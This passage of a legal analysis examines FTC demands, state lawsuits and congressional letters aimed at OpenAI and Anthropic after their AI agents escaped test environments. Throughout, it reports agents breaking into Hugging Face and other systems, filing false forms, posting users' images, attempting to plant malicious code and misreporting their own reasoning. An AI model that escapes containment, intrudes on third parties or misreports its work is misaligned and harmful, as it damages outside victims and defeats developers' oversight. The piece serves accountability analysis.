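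This argument would be weaker because OpenAI received a demand on the same day, but it wouldn't necessarily fail. Media Matters won even though the FTC had sent demands to 16 other organisations in the boycott investigation. The D.C. Circuit observed that the FTC hadn't shown those demands were as sweeping as the one to Media Matters. So a judge might well be suspicious if Anthropic's demand went much further than OpenAI's and asked about the company's political positions.

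But the FTC has a far better innocent explanation this time, because Anthropic has admitted that its agents broke into other organisations' systems. Even if an official did want to punish Anthropic, the agency could defeat the claim by showing that it would have sent the demand anyway. The FTC had no comparable grounds in the Media Matters case, where it was responding to an article whose accuracy it didn't dispute.

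To sue before the FTC did, Anthropic would also need to show that the demand was already suppressing its speech. It would need evidence, for example, that staff had stopped publishing safety research or that outside researchers had stopped working with the company. Legal costs and nervous investors wouldn't be enough.

OpenAI's position looks even weaker because it has no comparable court finding to cite. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, said it was "almost unheard of" for a federal court to block an agency's demand before the agency tries to enforce it. The 2026 rulings have made this less rare for advocacy and medical groups. A retaliation suit by OpenAI would be unlikely to succeed and would draw attention to its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

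### A demand to METR

If METR receives a third-party demand, as is likely, it would have the same deadlines and rights as the companies. The FTC might ask for its notes, its correspondence with OpenAI and Anthropic, and drafts showing what OpenAI removed before publication. A confidentiality agreement with OpenAI wouldn't excuse METR from complying, though it might oblige METR to warn OpenAI first.

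METR's nonprofit status probably wouldn't excuse it from answering. The FTC can enforce Section 5 only against corporations that carry on business for their own profit or that of their members, which excludes most genuine charities. Its power to demand information has no such limit, because the U.S. Code allows it to serve any "legal entity". Ferguson relied on that wording against the academy, and added that the FTC can demand records to check whether a nonprofit really is one.

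The FTC could therefore use METR as a witness much more easily than it could sue METR, because to sue it would have to show that METR operated for someone's profit. An investigator might ask about METR's free use of OpenAI's models, but that looks like weak evidence of a profit motive.

A demand could still discourage this kind of work. Answering one takes lawyers and staff time, a greater burden for a small organisation than for OpenAI. An evaluator that expects the government to read its notes may write fewer of them, and a developer may let outsiders see less. The Media Matters case is some evidence that a demand alone can drive collaborators away, though that demand came amid two years of attacks on the organisation.

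The risk of exposing developers is easier to overstate. The FTC can demand the same transcripts from OpenAI directly, so a developer couldn't hide them by refusing METR access. METR adds its analysis and its record of dealing with the company. A narrow request for those, with time to answer, would probably do little damage. If officials treated METR as a suspect, as some of the September coverage suggested they might, other evaluators would have more reason to stay away.

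METR would have a stronger objection if the FTC asked who funds it. On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a state's demand for a nonprofit's donor information had injured the group even before any court enforced it, because the demand would deter donors (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). The ruling let the group challenge the demand in court without deciding that the demand was unlawful. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the ruling a potentially powerful tool for recipients of civil investigative demands, especially where a demand burdens speech or association. A request for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack would not burden either very much.

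### How long such inquiries take

The FTC had already sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand (CID) in 2023. The *Washington Post* published the 20-page document that July. In it, the FTC asked about complaints that ChatGPT had made false or harmful statements about people, how OpenAI trained its models and handled personal data, and a bug that had exposed some users' chats and payment details. More than three years later, there is no public record of a complaint or settlement arising from it.

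In September 2025, the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they make money from companion chatbots and how they test them for harm to children and teenagers. These were study orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which the agency can issue without suspecting a violation. It can't use them to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, because its rules make civil investigative demands (CIDs) the only compulsory tool in those investigations. The chatbot orders are a poor guide to what the FTC will do about the agents, but they help show how quickly it moves.

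Earlier FTC studies varied widely in length. The FTC sent orders about AI partnerships to OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies in January 2024 and published a staff report a year later. Its study of social media and video streaming lasted from December 2020 to September 2024. At a similar pace, the chatbot study would finish between September 2026 and mid-2029.

An investigation has no fixed end date. If the FTC decides that the companies need to change something, it can negotiate a consent order or start a case. If not, staff can close the investigation, but the FTC can reopen it at any time. Judging by the 2023 demand to OpenAI, a public answer may take a long time. The FTC has moved faster this time in at least one respect, though, demanding executives' testimony within two weeks of asking for documents.

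## Can consumer protection law reach an AI agent that enters someone else's system?

The FTC could plausibly bring a case over some of the incidents, though no court appears to have decided whether Section 5 covers a break-in by an AI agent. The agency would have to show that OpenAI or Anthropic misled its customers (deception), or that careless testing put consumers at risk of serious harm (unfairness). Its best unfairness case is probably the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had weeks of warning signs and restarted its tests anyway. Injury to consumers would be the hardest thing to prove, since the agents mostly hit companies and government agencies. A deception case would avoid that problem, but the FTC would have to identify a claim that was misleading when the company made it.

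### The two tests

The FTC set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress on 14 October 1983, 43 years to the day before it sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the FTC (1983), a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- A claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers. The agency doesn't have to find anyone who actually fell for it.
- The consumers in question are acting reasonably. A company isn't liable for foolish misreadings, but if its claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, it is liable for the false one.
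- The claim or omission is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it generally treats safety claims the same way.

Congress wrote the unfairness test into law in 1994. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45*, the FTC can call a practice unfair only if all of these are true:

- The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
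- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

The FTC may use established public policy as supporting evidence but not as its main ground, so it couldn't win just by arguing that hacking violates that policy.

The wording comes from the FTC's 1980 policy statement, which explains the terms. A substantial injury usually involves money, health or safety. Emotional harm alone ordinarily doesn't qualify, but a small harm to many people can. When weighing costs and benefits, the agency also considers whether a remedy would discourage innovation.

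Neither ABC nor CBS named the specific conduct under investigation, as Bot Mutiny noted, so the agency could use either test, or both.

### What the companies claimed and what they knew

The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI suggests what evidence the agency would use in a deception case. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC asked for the company's advertisements and public statements about what its products could do, its disclosures about their risks, and its research into how consumers understood them. The marketing materials that Curi listed among the new demands could serve the same purpose.

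One useful claim comes from Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic said the model had a safety profile at least as good as any other leading model's and low rates of misaligned behaviour. The month before, an early version had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test.

Anthropic didn't discover the intrusion until August, so nothing suggests that it lied. But the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company knew its claim was false. It also treats a factual claim as deceptive if the company lacked a reasonable basis for it. The agency could argue that Anthropic lacked one because it hadn't checked its test records properly. Anthropic could answer that one intrusion in a very large number of runs is still a low rate.

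Anthropic's July claim that Claude had believed the real systems were fake may be more vulnerable. Anthropic admitted in September that the claim was too strong, which comes close to conceding that it lacked a reasonable basis for the claim. The FTC would still have to show that the claim gave customers a misleading picture of Claude.

Both companies also made more precise claims about how well their safeguards would prevent such attacks. OpenAI, for example, estimated a more than hundredfold reduction. Customers could reasonably rely on claims like these, and the FTC can check them against the original experiments. The results help the companies if they hold up, but if either company left out bad results, its claim would be one of the easiest for the FTC to challenge.

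The FTC might base a case against OpenAI on what the company didn't disclose. OpenAI's staff knew for almost two months that agents had got online before the company told the public, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC treats the sale of a product as an implied promise that it is fit for its purpose, so it could argue that buyers assume an agent won't attack third parties.

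The agency's proposed policy statement on AI would add little to this argument. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that it is aimed at companies that steer their systems towards undisclosed objectives. But OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack Hugging Face. The public evidence also doesn't include a dated promise to customers that OpenAI's internal alerts had already shown to be false. If OpenAI made one, the FTC may find it in the marketing materials.

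### How the companies could answer

OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that their safety claims were about products as sold, with the filters on, just as a carmaker's safety claim isn't false because an engineer crashed a test car with the brakes removed. This is a good defence of claims about the filters, but it is weaker if the problem is the model's tendency to attack other people's systems, because customers are buying the model too.

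The companies also publish system cards, long reports on a new model's tests and known risks. The card for Opus 4.6 warned that the model sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer use without asking permission. How much such a warning helps depends on the audience, because the FTC judges claims aimed at specialists, such as drug advertisements to doctors, by what specialists know. It could expect a software developer to read a system card, but not someone who only wants a chatbot. Under the 1983 statement, fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline.

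Some of the companies' statements are too general to be factual promises. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, which no customer could measure. The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration and honestly held opinions. But in a 1978 case, it refused to dismiss "electronic miracle" as harmless exaggeration in an advertisement for a television antenna, because the phrase made the seller's other inflated claims more believable.

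The companies have also given the public some unusually blunt warnings. Amodei warned about a swarm of agents, and OpenAI delayed its newest model in September over safety concerns, according to the Associated Press. These warnings make it harder to argue that the companies presented AI as harmless. But a warning about future AI doesn't disclose to customers what today's models have already done.

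Voluntary disclosure might persuade the FTC to be lenient, but it wouldn't undo an earlier misleading claim. In the agency's view, a seller who deceives a buyer at first contact may have broken the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. Commenting on state inquiries into the Hugging Face attack, Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend told MLex (2026) that transparency should ideally come before a serious incident, not "after the fact".

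### What the FTC has charged in AI cases

The FTC's recent AI cases have mostly been about advertising. In September 2024, it announced Operation AI Comply, which comprised cases against five companies, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). One was DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025, under Chairman Ferguson, the agency charged Workado with advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when it scored 53% on general writing.

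Nair (2026), in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, counted at least 13 FTC AI cases by August, all of them about marketing. The article appears to be machine-written, so the count is only a rough guide, but DoNotPay and Workado both fit the pattern. In Workado's case, the FTC had a specific number and a test that contradicted it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims about how well their safeguards work are the nearest equivalent here.

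The agency has also brought an unfairness claim against a company over an AI system's mistakes. In 2023, before Ferguson joined the commission, it charged the pharmacy chain Rite Aid with failing to take reasonable steps to prevent errors by a facial recognition system that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the theory. The case also involved shoppers in the company's own stores, who were plainly consumers.

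In April, Commissioner Mark Meador said of the FTC's approach to AI, "We’re approaching this as enforcers who are trying to spot harm", according to Shadow AI Watch (2026). That approach would leave room for a case about agents if the agency can identify the harm.

### Careless security as an unfair practice

The FTC has been charging companies over weak data security since 2005. In the leading case, *FTC v. Wyndham*, hackers had entered a hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card details from more than 619,000 consumers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. The agency alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to look for malware that hackers had used in an earlier attack.

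In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if someone else caused it more directly. The court rejected Wyndham's argument that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimise the business itself, and noted that Wyndham could hardly have called the second and third attacks unforeseeable. But the appeal came before any trial, so the court took the FTC's allegations as true and didn't decide whether Wyndham had broken the law.

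By July, OpenAI was in much the same position as Wyndham after the first attack on its network, because OpenAI's agents had already escaped once and it resumed its hacking tests anyway. OpenAI's position is worse in one respect, because it failed to contain its own agents, whereas Wyndham was attacked by outside criminals. OpenAI can reply that, before resuming the tests, it blocked the weak points it had found.

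Two parts of the unfairness test would be fairly easy for the FTC to meet. The first is whether consumers could have avoided the harm, and Hugging Face's users had no way to expect the attack. The second is whether the benefits outweigh the harm. Hacking tests show developers and governments what a model could do in the wrong hands, but OpenAI could have kept that benefit by waiting until it had a sealed environment. The FTC would have to weigh the drawbacks of that delay against the risk of another escape.

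### What LabMD changed

LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. Its billing manager installed a file-sharing program at work, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security firm, found the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. When LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file. There was no evidence that any patient had suffered identity theft. An FTC administrative judge dismissed the agency's case because it hadn't proved a likely injury, but the commissioners overruled him.

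Tjoflat (2018), in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, assumed for the sake of argument that negligent data security could be unfair. He threw out the FTC's order on appeal because it required a reasonable security programme without naming any particular conduct that LabMD had to stop. He also wrote that an unfair practice must both injure consumers and violate a well-established policy found in the Constitution, a statute or the common law.

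This extra requirement probably wouldn't stop a case about agents. Tjoflat identified negligence law as the likely basis for the FTC's case against LabMD, and it applies at least as naturally to a developer that lets a hacking agent escape. Computer crime statutes also establish a clear policy against entering other people's systems, even if a developer without criminal intent didn't violate them.

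Manne, Hurwitz and Stout (2018), in *For LabMD, the Devil Is in the Not-So-Well Specified Details*, called the LabMD opinion "something of a rorschach test" for consumer protection scholars. Berin Szóka saw it as a long-awaited rebuke to the FTC's broad view of unfairness, while Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog thought it quite narrow. *Policing Cyberspace*, a law review comment, argued that the decision made the FTC's authority less clear and constrained it in practice. Solove and Hartzog's reading seems more accurate on liability, because the court assumed that LabMD's conduct was unfair and objected only to the order.

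### Are the victims consumers?

Most of the agents' victims weren't customers of the company whose agents attacked them, but that alone shouldn't defeat a case. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held an online cheque service liable after fraudsters used it to draw cheques on strangers' bank accounts. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), the Tenth Circuit upheld a judgment against a website that had sold people's confidential phone records. In both cases, the injured people had never dealt with the defendant.

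But they were individuals who had lost money or privacy, and Hugging Face is a company. The FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers when they buy things, but Hugging Face wasn't buying anything from OpenAI when the agents broke in. The agency would do better to focus on the people whose data Hugging Face held. OpenAI's agents did download some private data, but the public accounts don't make clear how sensitive it was. Anthropic's January intrusion may be more useful to the FTC, because the model read personal information.

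The choice of court could affect the result. The FTC could sue in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters and federal courts must follow *Neovi* but not *LabMD*. If it brought the case before its own administrative judge, the company could eventually appeal in any circuit where it does business, including the Eleventh Circuit, which decided *LabMD*.

Section 5 can also protect victims outside the United States. It covers foreign commerce if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States or the conduct caused foreseeable injury there, and it allows restitution for foreign victims. It could therefore cover users of the German-language forum DseWiki, or Australians affected by the Medicare breach, if the FTC could show a substantial injury. The provision expires on 30 September 2027, although Congress has extended it twice.

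### Is a test a practice in commerce?

OpenAI never planned to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so it could argue that the test was research and not commerce. That argument would have been stronger before 1975, when Congress changed "in commerce" to "in or affecting commerce". A company that breaks into another business's servers while testing models as part of product development is very likely affecting commerce.

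OpenAI might have a stronger argument about the purpose of unfairness law. In its 1980 statement, the FTC described most unfairness cases as efforts to stop sellers from obstructing consumers' free choices. In *Wyndham*, the agency could argue that a misleading privacy policy had stopped guests from choosing a safer hotel. Hugging Face's users, however, made no choice about OpenAI. The FTC would answer that this makes their injury even harder to avoid, but a sceptical judge might conclude that the dispute belongs in an ordinary negligence suit.

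### Is a near miss a likely injury?

Section 5 covers practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury, so the FTC can act before any injury occurs. The privacy law blog TeachPrivacy considers this a key point in *Wyndham*, because courts often dismiss data breach suits when nobody has suffered actual harm. Under the 1980 statement, a significant risk of concrete harm can be enough. The FTC's example was a 1973 settlement over free samples of razor blades that could have reached small children.

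Courts haven't settled how large the risk must be. In *LabMD*, the FTC argued that a large potential injury could make a practice unfair even if the injury was unlikely to happen. The Eleventh Circuit found that reading unreasonable in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), which suspended the FTC's order during the appeal, but the court's final opinion left the question open. The judges reached their 2016 view when courts still had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abolished that rule in 2024, so the FTC would now find it harder to defend its broad definition of "likely".

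The answer may depend on whether a court looks at one test run or the whole testing programme. At the 1.5% escape rate Anthropic measured for Opus 5.5, an attempt in any single run is unlikely, but if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in 300 runs is about 99%. Since Section 5 applies to practices, the FTC has a good argument for looking at the whole programme. It would still have to show that attempts were likely to cause substantial injury.

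In one of the closest calls, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. That incident would be of little use to the FTC because the UK's AI Security Institute, not Anthropic, was running the test.

### Does a developer answer for acts it did not order?

Neither company told its agents to attack a real organisation. But the FTC doesn't generally have to prove intent under Section 5. *Wyndham* and *Neovi* support holding a company responsible for harm it made possible and should have foreseen. The agency still brings such cases. In a March speech, Mufarrige (2026), who heads its consumer protection bureau, cited the payment company Paddle, which had agreed to pay $5 million to settle allegations that it processed payments unfairly and helped deceptive tech-support schemes.

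If foreseeability is the test, the date of each incident matters. OpenAI had reason to expect trouble from late May onward. Anthropic has a better excuse for its early intrusions, because it thought the test environments had no internet access. That excuse doesn't apply to the visa applications its model sent in August.

Ferguson has argued against making AI companies liable too readily. One of the five companies in Operation AI Comply was Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews. In 2024, the FTC charged it with giving users the means to deceive. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented because he thought the agency was condemning a tool merely because someone might misuse it. The FTC later set the order aside. Mintz noted that the White House had told the agency to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

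A developer could quote Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case to argue that building a model that might misbehave isn't unlawful in itself. But Rytr's customers decided what to do with its tool, whereas OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the break-in actually happened.

### Applying the tests

| Fact pattern | FTC's best theory | Weakest element | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
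| A company advertises a consumer product as safe | Deception | A misleading claim about the product as sold | Fair, if the FTC finds a specific claim |
| An unreleased model breaks into a company that holds other people's data | Unfairness | Substantial injury to consumers | Fair if the agents took sensitive personal data, otherwise weak |
| An agent files false forms but exposes no private data | Unfairness | Substantial injury to consumers | Poor |

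If a company advertised its agent as safe, the FTC would have little trouble showing that the claim was material, because people care whether an agent they buy is safe. It would struggle to show that the claim was misleading, since none of the known break-ins began with a customer using a released agent for ordinary work. One well-documented case of that kind would help the agency more than any number of incidents in which the filters were off.

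For the unreleased model, the FTC could prove much of its case from OpenAI's own chronology of alerts and decisions. It still needs evidence that ordinary people lost something of value. Hugging Face presumably spent money on investigation and repairs, but a court might see that as one company's claim for damages against another.

The false forms are the hardest to fit into either test. Neither the visa applications nor the false murder tip did any known harm. Even if detectives had believed the tip, they weren't consumers choosing a product, so a deception charge would fail too. A flood of false applications could delay real travellers, but 20 forms are far too few to count as a flood.

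Existing law may suit a less publicized incident better than any of these, one in which OpenAI's agents posted images from its own ChatGPT users on outside websites. At least until 2025, the company's privacy policy promised "commercially reasonable" measures to protect personal data, while warning that no internet transmission is fully secure. Wyndham's policy contained the same phrase and a similar warning, and the FTC still charged the company with deception, although the Third Circuit didn't rule on that charge.

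An unfairness claim over the images would depend partly on what they showed, because the Eleventh Circuit doubted in 2016 that a purely intangible loss of privacy could be a substantial injury. A deception claim would instead require the FTC to show that OpenAI's safeguards fell short of its promise and that the promise mattered to people deciding what to upload.

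## Who else is pursuing the companies over the same incidents?

California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Florida has cited the same attack in asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, and Alabama has subpoenaed the company's records. The states may find their cases easier to prove than the FTC would, because some state laws don't require an injury to consumers. None of the state actions below targets Anthropic, but House Democrats have questioned both companies. Private plaintiffs also filed a suit on 29 September.

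| Action | Date in 2026 | Forum | Legal basis | Aim | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 attorneys general to OpenAI | 3 August | None | Possible breaches of consumer protection and privacy laws | Preserve records, protect whistleblowers, stop risky hacking tests | Alabama has since issued a subpoena |
| House Democrats' letters to both companies | 10 August | Congress | Oversight | Logs, written answers, hearings | Anthropic answered in part |
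| Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI | 24 August | State investigation | Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Records of safeguards, model behaviour and damage | No reported lawsuit over the break-in |
| Florida's motion against OpenAI | 28 September | Highlands County circuit court | Consumer protection, negligence and nuisance claims from June | Temporary halt to new models without independent guardrails, plus limits on ChatGPT | No reported ruling |
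| California's suit against OpenAI | 16 November | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Court-ordered changes, penalties, restitution and profits | Pending |

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI Group, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that long predate AI agents. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets officials act against something that threatens the health, safety or property of a whole community, such as a polluted river.

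Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI's chronology supports much of this account.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deceived customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The complaint's introduction paraphrases these assurances without dating them. If Bonta can show that OpenAI made a specific promise about testing after its staff had seen agents escape, the FTC could use that evidence too. OpenAI couldn't then reply that its safety claims covered only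 finished products, but it could still argue that people choosing a chatbot don't care how the company secures its testing.

The complaint reveals that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, over four times the 19 cases it had published by mid-October. The two figures may not be comparable, since OpenAI can lose control of an agent that never reaches an outside system, and not all of the 19 cases were break-ins. But the gap helps explain why Bonta accuses OpenAI of hiding the full extent of the problem. He says the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

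OpenAI disputes that account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press the company had published technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That complaint has some basis, given Anthropic's four intrusions. But a prosecutor can reasonably start with OpenAI, because its staff saw weeks of warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

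The nuisance claim avoids the FTC's hardest problem, because Bonta doesn't have to show that the victims were consumers. But courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint they knew was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment, partly because it didn't think nuisance law should cover the sale of products. OpenAI could also argue that the attack was a single event that is now over. Bonta answers that similar incidents have since come to light, so the danger continues.

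*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted every Californian who saw a misleading safety claim, and a million people had seen one, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Courts have accepted high counts before. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after the trial judge counted each misleading communication about pelvic mesh as a separate violation.

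Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges. Since 2024, California has allowed its attorney general to seek that remedy in unfair competition cases.

California also has a law written for advanced AI, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. A loss of control counts as one only if someone dies or is injured, which may be why Bonta turned to older laws. OpenAI had previously reached an agreement with his office when it restructured as a for-profit business, KQED noted.

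### Florida's request to halt development

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the public knew about the agent incidents. The suit has ten counts, mostly about the design and marketing of ChatGPT, and seeks damages, profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Attorney General James Uthmeier added the agent incidents to the case on 28 September, when he asked for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. He also wants to ban the chatbot from using first-person language and from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. His motion argues that OpenAI can't control its technology,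 citing the Hugging Face attack, the Australian Medicare breach, the attempted hacks of US government sites and an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

Uthmeier argues that OpenAI's leaders have already publicly endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But a company can favour a slowdown that binds its competitors without agreeing to stop alone. Pusateri made roughly this point to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, saying that OpenAI wanted policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

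The larger difficulty is that judges normally fit an injunction to the violation. An order to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety would fit the June counts well. A ban on developing new models would go much further, and most of the agents Uthmeier cites weren't products Floridians could use. Some of the motion's evidence is also thin, such as Mills' anonymously sourced figure of tens of thousands of incidents.

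When Uthmeier filed the motion, OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models, which made an emergency order look less necessary. OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October. A search in early December found no ruling on the motion.

### The Republican attorneys general

The first coordinated state response came less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In a letter of 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and privacy statutes. They asked it to preserve 11 categories of material, including the notes that agents had left for one another and any staff complaints about safeguards. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and stop running the kind of hacking test that had led to the attack until it could show that it could do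 so safely.

The letter put OpenAI on notice that a court could penalise it for destroying relevant evidence, but it couldn't force the company to stop its tests. Its account of the facts relied on early press reports and is now partly out of date. For example, the attorneys general wrote that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal an answer key, but METR's findings later contradicted this. The error does little to weaken a consumer protection case, because OpenAI failed to contain the agents regardless of what they were looking for.

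Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall went further on 24 August by issuing a subpoena. He is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). He asked for the company's safety protocols, records of its models' behaviour and an account of all the damage from the hack (Gold, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). The account of the damage could be valuable to the FTC, because its unfairness case mainly lacks evidence of harm to ordinary people.

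### Congress

On 10 August, House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to both companies and called for hearings. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic, according to *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026). The Anthropic letter asked the company to release its logs and answer 17 questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

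One of those questions was about Anthropic's claim that Claude had thought the real systems were simulated. The members pointed out that the evidence seemed to be the models' written reasoning, which Anthropic's own research had found often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested the claim in any other way. Anthropic withdrew the claim a month later, after running experiments.

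Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient, complaining that the company had withheld the logs and failed to fully answer most of the questions. He listed several gaps:

- How often in the past year had a model in internal use acted outside its authorised container, and whom had Anthropic told?
- Which internal systems could a compromised model reach?
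- How had a model tried to obtain real money, and how close did it come?
- Had anyone warned Anthropic of the risk or noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July?
- Were the three known intrusions the only ones?

Anthropic answered the last question publicly a week later by disclosing a fourth intrusion. It had found the transcripts in August, so a congressional committee might want to know whether it found them before or after replying on 24 August. The coverage doesn't show whether Anthropic answered the other questions by Casar's new deadline of 15 September, or what OpenAI told the lawmakers directly. Casar did treat OpenAI's technical report of 26 August as the standard, and asked Anthropic to publish one of comparable depth.

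Casar and his colleagues could only ask, because Democrats were in the minority and the majority controls a committee's subpoenas. Democrats won the midterm elections and will take control of both houses in January 2027. Their committee chairs will then be able to compel documents and call executives to testify, usually in public, whereas the FTC questions witnesses in private.

A committee, unlike an individual member, also has the right to demand the companies' files from the FTC, so control of the committees matters here too. A committee might therefore get answers to some of Casar's unanswered questions without a new subpoena to Anthropic.

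Congress can't fine either company or order it to change its tests without passing a law. If a company defied a subpoena, the House could ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but Trump's appointees would decide whether to. The House could also sue, but that can take years. A public hearing may be a more effective threat, particularly for a company trying to sell shares.

### Private lawsuits

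Private plaintiffs can't sue under the FTC Act, so the suit of 29 September relies on unfair business practice law. In California, private plaintiffs can bring such a claim only if they lost money or property because of the practice. An ordinary ChatGPT user would struggle to show that the Hugging Face attack caused them such a loss.

Hugging Face could probably show a loss, but it might not recover much under California's law. Private plaintiffs can get restitution (the return of money or property the defendant took from them) but not damages, and OpenAI didn't receive the money Hugging Face spent on repairs. A negligence claim would suit Hugging Face better because it could seek compensation for the cost of the break-in.

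### The separate cases about chatbots

Much of the state litigation against OpenAI concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, not agents breaking into computers. In June, several states subpoenaed the company over user safety (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). The suit that a group of attorneys general filed on 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, is also about harm to users. According to Boone, at least eight states were suing by mid-November, with allegations that ChatGPT harmed children, gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. These cases use some of the same consumer laws as the agent cases, but a ruling that ChatGPT harmed its users wouldn't establish that OpenAI ran its hacking tests carelessly.

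### What states can do that the FTC can't

States can seek penalties for a company's first violation of their consumer laws, which the FTC generally can't do under Section 5. In the same suit, they can also bring claims under common law, which judges developed through their rulings. Florida's suit includes negligence and nuisance claims because the state's Attorney General can enforce both consumer law and common law in the public interest. The FTC has no general power to bring negligence or nuisance claims.

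California's Unfair Competition Law can require less proof than the FTC's unfairness test, because Attorney General Bonta wouldn't have to show substantial consumer injury. He could also treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. If OpenAI's conduct broke a computer crime or privacy statute, he could sue over it even if no customer had lost money.

The FTC's advantage is that it can seek a single order covering a company's conduct nationwide. OpenAI would probably challenge a Florida order that controlled research in San Francisco. California is better placed than Florida to seek such an order because OpenAI has its headquarters there.

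The investigators can share some of what they learn. The FTC may pass the companies' files to state attorneys general in confidence, but it doesn't have to, and a Republican-led agency may be less eager to help Bonta than to help Uthmeier or Marshall. Whether a state can send its own files to the FTC depends on that state's confidentiality rules. Both sides can read public court filings, and the FTC already has California's figure of more than 80 losses of control.

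OpenAI also has to keep its answers consistent. If it gave Alabama and the FTC different accounts of when its staff noticed the escaped agents, either investigator could use the difference against it. This gives OpenAI a reason to seek a joint settlement, although states that want penalties may not agree on terms with the FTC, which can't easily impose them.

### Does federal policy block these suits?

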